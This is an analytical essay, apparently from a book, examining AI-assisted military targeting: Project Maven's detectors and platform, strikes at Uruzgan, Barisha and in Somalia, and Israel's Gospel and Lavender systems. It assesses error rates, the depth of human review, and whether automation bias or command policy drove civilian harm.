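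In January 2010 Lieutenant General David Deptula, the US Air Force's top intelligence official, warned that the service could soon be "swimming in sensors and drowning in data", according to Infowarrior's copy of the news report *Military Deluged in Intelligence From Drones*. The newest drones, Reapers, would soon record in ten directions at once and later in as many as 65. The Air Force was adding 2,500 analysts to keep up.

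A year later ClearanceJobs (2011) reported that surveillance data had grown by 1,600% since September 2001. By then the Air Force's network was reviewing about 1,000 hours of video a day, which takes 125 people watching for eight hours each without a break. A single Reaper recording in 65 directions around the clock would have added another 1,560 hours a day. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, some drones filmed day and night without anyone ever looking at the footage.

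### Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, killing up to 23 civilians and wounding 12. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, 2010) summarises Major General Timothy McHale's inquiry. The commander of a Special Forces team in the village of Khod believed the vehicles carried insurgents coming to attack him. The vehicles were still seven miles away and he could not see them, so he relied on a Predator drone whose crew was at an air base in Nevada.

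The Predator crew had help from video analysts, called screeners, at a base in Florida. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011), a civilian contractor supervised six enlisted analysts and condensed what they saw into short chat messages. The crew read these, and the pilot radioed what he thought was important to an air controller on the ground.

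Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory, sets the messages beside the crew's recorded conversation.

| Local time | The screeners' message | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 05:34 | A man in the pick-up has a possible weapon | The pilot reports a possible rifle |
| 05:36 | At least one child is near the SUV | The camera operator swears, then concedes "maybe a teenager" |
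| 05:38 | Two children are at the SUV | The pilot reports "two possible children" |
| 05:40 | A man helps a child into the SUV | The crew see a scuffle in the pick-up, and the pilot reports possible human shields without asking the screeners |
| After 06:17 | An adolescent is near the SUV | The camera operator says "teenagers can fight" |

The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to identify children but not rifles. Later he told his crew that he would make a radio call and then see in the chat that the screeners had said the same thing. Gregory points out that this reversed their roles, since the screeners were supposed to make the expert identification and the crew to pass it on.

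McHale concluded that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" any sign that the convoy was not attacking. He also criticised the command posts. He described the work of the young officer on duty at the Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar as "a pretty passive kind of watching". The officer, who had been in the post for three weeks, made no entry in the log for two hours while the Predator's video played on a giant screen and his seniors slept.

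The screeners did better than one might expect from the outcome. They saw the children, and their supervisor reported that the vehicles had turned off the road and were no longer heading for the troops. McHale found that nothing the screeners did or failed to do had harmed the decision. But the supervisor later changed "children" to "adolescents" for people she judged to be between 7 and 13 years old, and nobody seems to have recognised the women until a helicopter crew noticed brightly coloured clothing and stopped firing.

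*In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) reports that Air Force and Army officials named information overload as an underlying cause of the Uruzgan strike. This is plausible for the Predator crew, who were following the video, the chat and the radio at once. But there was no shortage of people watching. Gregory notes that the commander in Florida had doubled up every screening position that night. Software that put a box around each child would have added another report to those the crew disbelieved. The amount of unwatched video is therefore a much better argument for automatic detection than Uruzgan is.

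### How the software finds a truck

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) describes it as initially a narrow experiment to help analysts who were searching drone footage frame by frame. Its first director was Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel.

To train a detector of this kind, people look at frames of video, draw a rectangle around each object, and choose a name for it from a list, such as "truck" or "person". Gregory Allen, who later co-wrote the CSIS explainer, reported in December 2017 that people had labelled more than 150,000 images for Maven's first training sets, and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January. Labelling a million images at a minute each would take one person about nine working years.

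The software that learns from these labels is a neural network, a distant descendant of the perceptron but with millions of adjustable weights in many layers. For each frame, it produces many candidate boxes. Each box has a position, a width, a height and a score between 0 and 1 for every name on the list.

During training, a program compares the candidate boxes with those a person drew. It usually measures the match as:

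overlap score = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

Suppose the labeller's box is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the network's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 20 = 600 pixels and together cover 1,000, so the overlap score is 0.6. Engineers often count anything above 0.5 as a correct location. Small errors matter more when the object is small. For a distant car that is 10 pixels long, a shift of 4 pixels along its length reduces the score to 0.43.

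The program adds up the network's errors, which include badly placed boxes, wrong names, and boxes where the labeller drew none. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the total, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the total, and repeats the process with more images. Cornell's engineers had to write separate programs to find an object and turn it upright before the perceptron could classify it. A modern network learns to do all this from the labelled images, if there are enough of them.

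When the network is in use, a threshold hides low-scoring boxes from the analyst, as with the launcher detector. The Maven Smart System shows the remaining boxes in yellow over the live video. A score of 0.8 means that a box has an 80% chance of being right only if the developers have checked the scores against similar footage. A network trained in a desert can keep giving high scores in snow, even if most of its boxes there are wrong.

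Even a low error rate can produce many false detections in video. At 30 frames a second, 1,000 hours of video a day contain 108 million frames, so one false box per thousand frames would produce 108,000 false boxes a day. Designers can reduce the number by showing a box only if it persists over several frames, much as SAGE linked radar echoes into tracks. This removes brief errors but not lasting ones, such as a boulder that looks like a truck for as long as the camera points at it.

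### The people who label

Labelling is also perceptual labour, but it is done by other people, often months earlier and far from any command post. The journalist Lee Fang reported in 2019 that Google, Maven's first major technology partner, had used Figure Eight, which hands out small labelling tasks to gig workers online. Some workers on such platforms earned about a dollar an hour, and those who labelled data for Maven apparently did not know what their work was for.

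A labeller and a screener may look at the same kind of picture, but the screener has more ways to express doubt. The supervisor in Florida, who had watched the convoy for hours, could write "possible weapon", change her mind, or answer a question from the crew if they had asked one. A labeller typically sees a frame without its history and has to pick a name from the list. Her doubt goes unrecorded unless several people label the same image and someone notes where they disagreed.

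Her mistakes also last longer. If labellers overlook a tenth of the trucks, the training program treats those trucks as empty ground and penalises the network for finding them. If the list contains "person" but not "child", the network cannot report a child, even when the camera shows one clearly. And if the instructions told labellers to count a ten-year-old as an adolescent, as the screener in Florida did, the network would do the same in every video it processed.

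Analysts can correct some of this. CSIS notes that users of the Maven Smart System can check the software's labels, and developers could train the next version on those users' corrections. But analysts mostly judge the boxes the software draws, so their corrections would include many false alarms and few missed trucks. An agency has the same problem when it chooses new search words from messages that its old words selected.

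### From detector to platform

Google let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in 2018. Palantir, which sells software for combining data from many sources, took over as the main partner. CSIS says this happened shortly after Google withdrew, but Pigman dates it to 2024.

Palantir's product, the Maven Smart System, addresses the problem of gathering data, which is separate from detection. Cukor said in March 2026 that before such technology, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and only about 3% analysing it. These are round numbers and he was defending his own programme, but Licklider's diary showed a similar pattern. Analysts had to consult separate systems for drone video, radar images, intercepts and documents, and sometimes carried printouts between terminals.

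The new platform puts these on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects an object the software has detected, and the system lists nearby aircraft or other weapons, ranked by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike, and watches the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. In September he told a reporter that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

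Maven therefore started with acquiring information, the first of the four stages that Parasuraman and his colleagues described, and now reaches into all four. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports, based on conversations with the company in May 2026, that a customer can automate the steps in between until a person only approves the target. That would be level 5 on the ten-level scale. In one example, the platform sends the target to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot decides only whether to release the missile.

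The transfers between systems were slow, but some of them probably had an unplanned benefit. A person who retypes coordinates from one system into another may notice that the two show different things at that location. Removing this step removes someone who has to look at the target, but that person may also miss the discrepancy or introduce a new error, so it is not possible to say in general whether the change makes a strike safer.

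The programme has changed offices several times. It began under the Pentagon's undersecretary for intelligence. In 2022 the Biden administration divided it between two agencies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, took over the detectors, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the platform to move entirely to the digital office within 30 days and made it a programme of record, which gives it a permanent line in the defence budget. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system that manages strikes.

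This moves the platform from an agency whose main job is to interpret images correctly to one whose main job is to spread the use of AI. The move may make little practical difference, since the NGA still has its analysts, but somebody has to be responsible for measuring how often the detections are right. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon wasn't tracking progress towards concrete goals in the wider command-and-control effort that Maven now belongs to.

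Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, and CSIS uses that rate to estimate that Maven now has about 80,000. The U.S. Army War College (2026) mentions logistics and disaster relief among Maven's uses, so many users presumably never work on targeting.

### What the language model does

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks. Claude has since supplied the text functions in Maven. Users can ask questions about the battlefield in ordinary English, have documents analysed, and build small assistants for particular jobs. Another tool helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies.

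Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* argues that Claude serves as a sophisticated interface to Maven's other parts, most of which are older, and does not directly recommend targets. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, describes a larger role. He told Katrina Manson, the journalist who wrote *Project Maven* (2026), that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time, and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends.

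The two descriptions are compatible, but "interface" may understate the model's role. Nobody can read thousands of detections, so a useful answer has to leave out nearly all of them. If an officer asks what has changed around a village this week and the model's answer lists three vehicles, that selection influences the officer's choice of target even though the model didn't recommend one.

Anthropic's part in this is uncertain. In 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "any lawful use", because it wanted to keep its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their models on classified networks. If Claude is replaced, what analysts have learned about when it tends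 to be wrong may not apply to its successor.

In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, announced that the agency had begun distributing certain standard intelligence products that "no human hands" had worked on, labelled as such. Leaving out the analyst may be sensible for a daily count of aircraft at an airfield, where the next day's image will probably expose a gross error. It would be much riskier for a report on what a building is used for, which might go unquestioned for years. To know how much to trust these products, readers would need their error rates as well as the label.

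### Accuracy, speed and staffing

In February 2024 Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, published figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, one of Maven's main test users. The corps's people correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's software. In snow, the software's rate fell below 30%. According to Manson's book, the first generation of detectors was less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions, and at times less than 10%.

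These figures are old, and no newer comparison between the software and analysts seems to be public. CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically by all accounts, but gives no accuracy figure. The old figures also lack a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many of the objects the software labelled as tanks were actually trucks.

Suppose, however, that 60% and 84% are hit rates, the shares of tanks that the software and the analysts find in the images they search. If analysts have time for only a tenth of the images, they will find about 8% of the tanks. Software that searches every image will find about seven times as many, so it can be well worth having even if it is much worse than a person at examining a single picture. But if analysts used to look at every image and now see only what the software flags, they cannot find more than 60% of the tanks. If they recognise 84% of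 the flagged tanks, the total falls from 84% to about 50%. The same detector would therefore improve the search of a desert that nobody was watching but harm the search of a small area that analysts knew well.

Manson reported in 2024 that one targeting officer thought he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That would cut the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. At the faster rate, he could have approved the thousand or so targets of the first day of the Iran campaign in twelve and a half hours. In 45 seconds he can probably see whether the yellow box contains a launcher, but he can't do much to check whether the information about the site is current.

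Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote in a 2024 report that about 20 people from the 18th Airborne Corps, during the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Probasco was an outside researcher, but her evidence came from the corps's own exercises, and nobody tested the two cells on the same problem.

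Exercise planners know where the targets are, so the corps could in principle have measured how many its 20 people found and how many they got wrong. The published comparison is instead about how much work the cell could do. CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing the quality of judgement, but its evidence is about output. In the 1990s, the designers of SAIP likewise claimed that three people could replace eight without giving evidence about the quality of their judgement.

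### Barisha, 2019

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was going home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press.

According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the British monitoring group Airwars that draws here on Manson's book, Maven's software then detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed the two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that he was a civilian victim and never released the results of a second review.

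If this account is accurate, the software correctly reported a vehicle. Any test of a detector would count that as a hit, and a detector with no misses or false alarms would have produced the same alert. But the software had not identified whose vehicle it was or what the men inside were doing, and as far as is known, nobody else had either.

People had understandably missed the vehicle because they were looking at the compound. For the same reason, nobody had watched the men leave the olive press before the alert came. The observers at Uruzgan had hours of such context and still misread it, but the commander here had none when he had to interpret a vehicle that appeared suddenly next to one of the most dangerous raids of the war.

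Calling this automation bias would be premature. It isn't public what the software displayed, how long the commander had, or whether anyone tried to check. He may have trusted the software too readily, or he may have reacted as he would have if a soldier had pointed out the same vehicle. The account also depends on Manson's sources, and the military has not published its own version of Maven's role.

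### Somalia, 2017 to 2019

Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. Airwars had recorded alleged US strikes in the country since 2007, so it could compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives Airwars' figures. The last column and the row for deaths per strike below are calculated from them.

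| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. If the 153 later strikes had been as deadly as the earlier ones, they would have killed at least 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

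The change in risk per strike is also uncertain. The proportions in the table imply about 9 strikes with civilian casualties before Maven and a little over 30 afterwards. If the underlying risk had not changed, a difference of that size would still occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

The rules for strikes also changed earlier in 2017, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration relaxed that standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. Common Dreams cites a count of 48 US strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years in office and 63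 in 2019 alone.

The looser rules took effect some months before Maven did, so the "before" period includes strikes under both sets of rules. A fairer analysis would compare only the months of 2017 after the rule change with the period with Maven. This would hold the rules roughly constant but leave few strikes to compare.

The Pentagon chose Somalia deliberately. Colin Carroll, who ran Maven's integration, told Manson that it was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and she writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk. In an interview published by the Mail & Guardian, a drone pilot and analyst who served in Somalia in 2018 described "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes". If checking was already poor where Maven was sent, high civilian harm after its arrival is weak evidence about the software.

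Despite these objections, Maven may have increased the number of civilians killed, even if it left the risk of each strike unchanged. One of its purposes was to find more targets faster, so it may have caused some of the additional strikes. Adjusting for the number of strikes, as the calculation above does, removes that effect from the comparison along with the effect of the new rules.

The counts are disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, although its internal documents listed seven reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019. A later tally, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, puts civilian deaths at 91 to 167, while the US has confirmed 5. Airwars relies largely on local reports, which may have become more complete as the campaign attracted attention. But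 the official numbers are so small that a comparison based on them could show very little.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the other published version of the investigation, says there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. It does not claim that Maven caused the increase, though its title may suggest otherwise. The finding that evidence is lacking holds up. Palantir replied that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but its published answer contained no figures.

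The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi considers it almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Disclosure would help with individual strikes like the one at Barisha, where investigators could ask what the software showed and what anyone did to check it. Even with disclosure, there may be too few strikes to tell whether AI changed the overall rate of harm. To detect a rise from one strike in seven to one in five with reasonable reliability, a researcher would need more than 500 strikes in each group, and Airwars recorded only 217 in all four years.

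## Lavender and the Gospel: Israeli systems that search stored data for people and buildings to strike

At Barisha, Maven's software detected a vehicle, but nobody knew whose it was. Two Israeli systems address that kind of question. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other structures to strike, and Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Israel used both in the Gaza war, which began after Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. By February 2026 the war had killed more than 72,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry.

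These systems work mainly on records, such as phone calls, contacts, movements and old intelligence files. Their mistakes are harder to catch than those of an object detector, which works on a picture that an analyst can check. No picture shows that a man belongs to Hamas, so the analyst has to infer it from records, and if she uses the same ones as the software, she may well repeat its mistake.

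Most public information about the two systems comes from anonymous Israeli officers and from the military's replies to them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the officers' claims without full access to the military's systems.

### The target bank and the Gospel

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had long kept a target bank, a list of coordinates for people and infrastructure belonging to Hamas and Hezbollah. According to a December 2024 Washington Post report, analysts once had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to approve the target before it entered the bank, and analysts had to keep the entry up to date.

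Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the software produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that these figures count proposed targets, and that strikes may not have risen as much. But if every proposal had needed as much checking as before, the military would have needed about 730 times as many people to check them.

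Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, had written a book under a pen name about this "human bottleneck", by which he meant both the search for targets and their approval.

The Gospel combines the results of hundreds of smaller programs that search a shared store of intelligence known as "the pool". Some use ordinary computer vision. One searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former officer told the Post that such tools reduced a week's work to 30 minutes. After the Gospel suggests a target, an analyst vets it and a senior officer adds it to the target bank.

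On 2 November 2023 the military announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. That is about 450 a day, more than four times Kochavi's rate. Either the software had become much faster or many of the targets were already in the target bank, which, according to the Post, ran low early in the war.

The military also used records to estimate how many civilians remained near a target. One soldier told the Post about a program his unit used in a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program divided the number of phones connecting to a nearby mobile tower by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25% or less, a green light appeared, and a commander could decide whether to bomb.

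Suppose 4,000 people normally live in a district and 800 phones are connected. The result is 20%, so the light is green. If half of the people still there are children without phones or adults with flat batteries, the true figure is 40%. Even if the district average were correct, one building could be crowded while many others were empty. The soldier thought that phoning residents would have been more accurate but much slower.

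### Stored calls and language tools

Harvest's users had to choose keywords before the machine searched. But if an agency keeps every call, an officer can return years later to conversations between people nobody was interested in at the time.

According to The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*, which draws on reporting by the Guardian, Unit 8200 had stored Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022, reportedly capturing millions a day. Leaked documents mention 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though it is unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. At one megabyte a minute, that much audio would take about 190 million hours to hear, or some 96,000 working years. Software therefore has to transcribe the calls and select the few that anybody hears. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that officers used the stored calls to prepare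 air strikes and identify targets.

Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). After the Guardian's report in August, it hired a law firm to look again. On 25 September its president told employees that the company had found evidence for parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the defence ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). By then Unit 8200 may already have moved the calls out of the Netherlands, within days of the August report, according to an extract from the Guardian republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

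Microsoft completed the inquiry in June 2026 with the same findings. It promised stricter checks on contracts with security agencies and a new channel for anonymous reports. But The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reports that neither Microsoft nor its lawyers looked at the stored data, because of the company's rules on customer privacy. The inquiry therefore supports the claim that the ministry used the storage and AI services, but cannot show how the stored calls influenced any strike.

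According to the Post, Unit 8200's own audits found that some of its language programs misinterpreted important Arabic slang and that another was less accurate than a human officer. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish calls about bombs from calls about fruit.

Meanwhile the unit was cutting its Arabic specialists. Sariel's book had predicted that within five years technology could replace 80% of analysts who specialised in foreign languages. By October 2023, 60% of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share a decade earlier. Two former senior commanders told the Post that this emphasis on technology was a significant reason the attack of 7 October surprised Israel. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plan for breaking through the border but could not get a meeting with the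 unit's top commanders in time.

Former commanders have an interest in blaming the changes their successors made, and intelligence chiefs ignored good analysts long before they had AI. Still, the example is striking because the work of perceiving and remembering had succeeded, in that the analyst had recognised the plan, but nobody with authority listened.

More recent tools may handle slang better. +972 Magazine's *Israel is building a ChatGPT-like tool weaponizing surveillance of Palestinians* reported in 2025 that Unit 8200 was training a language model on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations. The Israeli military also wanted an AI assistant to process documents and audio. A Google employee requested access to the company's Gemini model for this purpose in November 2024, according to documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Common Dreams.

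### How Lavender scores people

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with its Hebrew sister site Local Call, first described the system publicly. Its sources, six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, said that Lavender rated almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

Sariel's book gives examples of features that could raise such a rating, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Three people familiar with the systems told the Post much the same about Lavender itself.

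Developers trained the system on people whom Israel already considered to be militants. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist in Berlin, calls the method positive-unlabelled learning. The program has examples of members but no reliable examples of non-members, because the rest of the population includes members whom nobody has found. It learns which patterns are common among the known members and rare among everyone else. In the simplest version:

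share of people with a pattern who are members = share who are known members ÷ share of all members who are known

Suppose 20% of the people with a certain pattern of contacts are known members, and the army knows a quarter of all members. Then about 80% of the people with that pattern are members. If the army knows half of all members, the figure is 40%. Nobody can directly observe what share of members the army knows. An error in that share would leave the ranking of names unchanged but alter how likely membership is at any given score.

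The formula also assumes that known members are typical of unknown ones. One of the six officers, a senior one whom +972 calls B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, so the assumption was probably false for the people the military now wanted to find. Another source said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He thought this made the system more likely to select civilians who communicated in similar ways.

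War also changes how well a feature distinguishes militants from other people. Suppose that in peacetime 20% of militants and 2% of other people change both phone and address within a few months. Making both changes then multiplies the odds that someone is a militant by ten. If bombing and displacement raise the figures to 80% and 70%, the same behaviour is very weak evidence, but a program trained on peacetime records would still give it heavy weight. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, although it did not have full access to Lavender's inputs.

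### The sample and the 37,000 names

According to the +972 investigation, the military at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Commanders then approved its sweeping use. At its peak, the system marked some 37,000 people.

If 10% of these identifications were wrong, about 3,700 people with no such affiliation were on the list. The Lieber Institute at West Point also concludes that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

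Wrongly naming 3,700 of roughly 2.3 million residents would be a false-alarm rate of only about 0.16%, or one civilian in 600. As in the search for launchers, even a low rate produces many errors when the software examines so many non-targets.

The figure of 3,700 is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, the true error rate could have been anywhere from about 7% to 14% because of chance alone, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people. The investigation also doesn't explain how the staff decided who was affiliated. If they relied on the same phone records as Lavender, they could have missed cases where a militant had given his phone to a relative.

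A more serious problem is that the sample's error rate applies only to the threshold in use when the sample was taken. B. said that the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran out of targets, and that the system then began marking police and civil defence workers. As a hypothetical example, suppose the original threshold produced 20,000 names, of which 10% were wrong, and a lower one added 17,000, of which 30% were wrong. The full list would contain 7,100 wrong names, or 19%. Multiplying 37,000 by 10% assumes that the added names were as reliable as the original ones.

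However, the military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and nobody has published how many of the 37,000 it did attack. The witnesses disagree about how long the practice lasted. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came after about two weeks. Another said that a few weeks later the military began tracking everyone Lavender had marked.

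### How long officers spent on each name

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target and had "zero added value as a human". He checked only that the person was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women. At that pace, reviewing all 37,000 names would have taken about 206 hours, which five people could do in a working week.

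The check could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his brother. If 10 of every 100 names were wrong and 3 of those belonged to women, the check would remove those 3 and leave 7 wrong names among 97. B. said that most of Lavender's errors came from phones that had passed to another man.

After the check, programs such as "Where's Daddy?" tracked the marked people and alerted an officer when they seemed to be at home. Two sources said that in the first weeks of the war, commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Officers did not always confirm that the target was still in the house, so some strikes killed his family or neighbours while he was away.

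The Israeli military rejects much of this account. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a system. It said the database is meant to give analysts up-to-date information on members of armed groups, and is not a list of confirmed members whom the military may attack. It also denied having any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one.

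According to the statement, analysts must examine each case independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law and complies with further restrictions in the military's own directives. Commanders then weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians, using the information available at the time. The military denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In June 2024 it added that the Gospel only points analysts to objects that may be connected with armed groups, and that an authorised officer must approve each target. It later told the Post that such tools had reduced harm to civilians and made the human-led process more accurate.

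Most of the military's account describes what its directives require, so it could be true even if the officers accurately described what they did. Its denial of any prediction is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. He also emphasised that people make the final decision. A database can store such a score, so calling Lavender a database doesn't settle what it does.

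The Post's reporting supports parts of both accounts. The newspaper found that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the military reduced this to one when the war began. One person familiar with the system thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but said soldiers "sometimes cut all the work". In the Gaza division, some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that, at times, the only check was whether the target was male.

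Kahn and her co-authors write in a footnote to their 2026 paper that the early reports of review lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They cite only the Washington Post for this.

The Post's evidence makes it unlikely that 20 seconds was typical of all targets. But its range of three minutes to five hours covers buildings as well as people, and two of its sources described checks as cursory as the one B. described. It seems that brief review happened for some junior targets during part of the war, and that nobody outside the military knows how many targets were reviewed this way.

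Kahn and her colleagues make a stronger case about commanders, though it doesn't contradict the +972 investigation. B. described the check for men as the protocol after the sample, not his own shortcut. An officer can spend only 20 seconds on a name because his commanders have decided that the software is accurate enough.

### Overtrust or orders

If individual officers trusted Lavender too much, training or a display showing the evidence against each person on its list might help. Neither would help much if the orders called for only a brief check.

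Several facts point to orders. Commanders approved the use of the lists, set the limits on civilian deaths and reduced the number of human sources. B. said that superiors shouted at his team for more targets. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* is an openly partisan summary by Turkish state television of a later +972 investigation. It adds that Prime Minister Netanyahu heard two days into the campaign that the military had struck 1,500 targets, and asked why it was not 5,000.

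One officer who defended the system said that it was worth spending time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant. This suggests that spending little time on junior militants was a policy, because someone who simply believed Lavender's output would have had no reason to distinguish between the two.

Lack of staff is only a partial explanation. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the military's target centre early in the war. If each had spent 12 hours a day only checking the 37,000 names, they could have finished in a little over ten days while giving each name an hour, which is 180 times as long as 20 seconds. However, they also had other work, including the Gospel's suggestions, and an hour may not be enough to establish who someone is.

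B. said that Lavender had "proven itself" and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. He knew about the 10% error rate and accepted it, so his trust isn't clearly automation bias. Critics can object to accepting that error rate on moral or legal grounds without claiming that he misjudged the software.

But the commanders may have misjudged it. If they kept relying on the 90% figure after lowering the threshold, or after displacement had changed how people used their phones, their orders had automation bias built in, even if the officers who followed them were sceptical. The Post found that the reports some commanders received didn't show whether a recommendation came from software or from human sources, so those commanders could not have adjusted their trust to the source.

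Some decisions fit neither explanation neatly. One officer said that he had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen. Nobody had ordered him to, but he knew that his superiors wanted more strikes.

The military's own records could settle much of this:

| Record | If officers trusted the software too much | If they were carrying out a policy |
|---|---|---|
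| Time spent on each name | Falls gradually and differs between officers | Falls for everyone when a new instruction takes effect |
| Files opened before approval | Officers skip evidence that the rules tell them to read | The rules don't ask them to read it |
| Names rejected | Few, even when the file contains clear contrary evidence | Few, because the instructions leave few grounds for rejection |
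| Checks on senior and junior targets | Brief for both | Brief mainly for junior ones |
| Threshold changes | No clear link to demands from above | Follow requests for more targets |

Officers who follow a rule to check very little may come to believe that little checking is needed, especially if they never hear about their mistakes.

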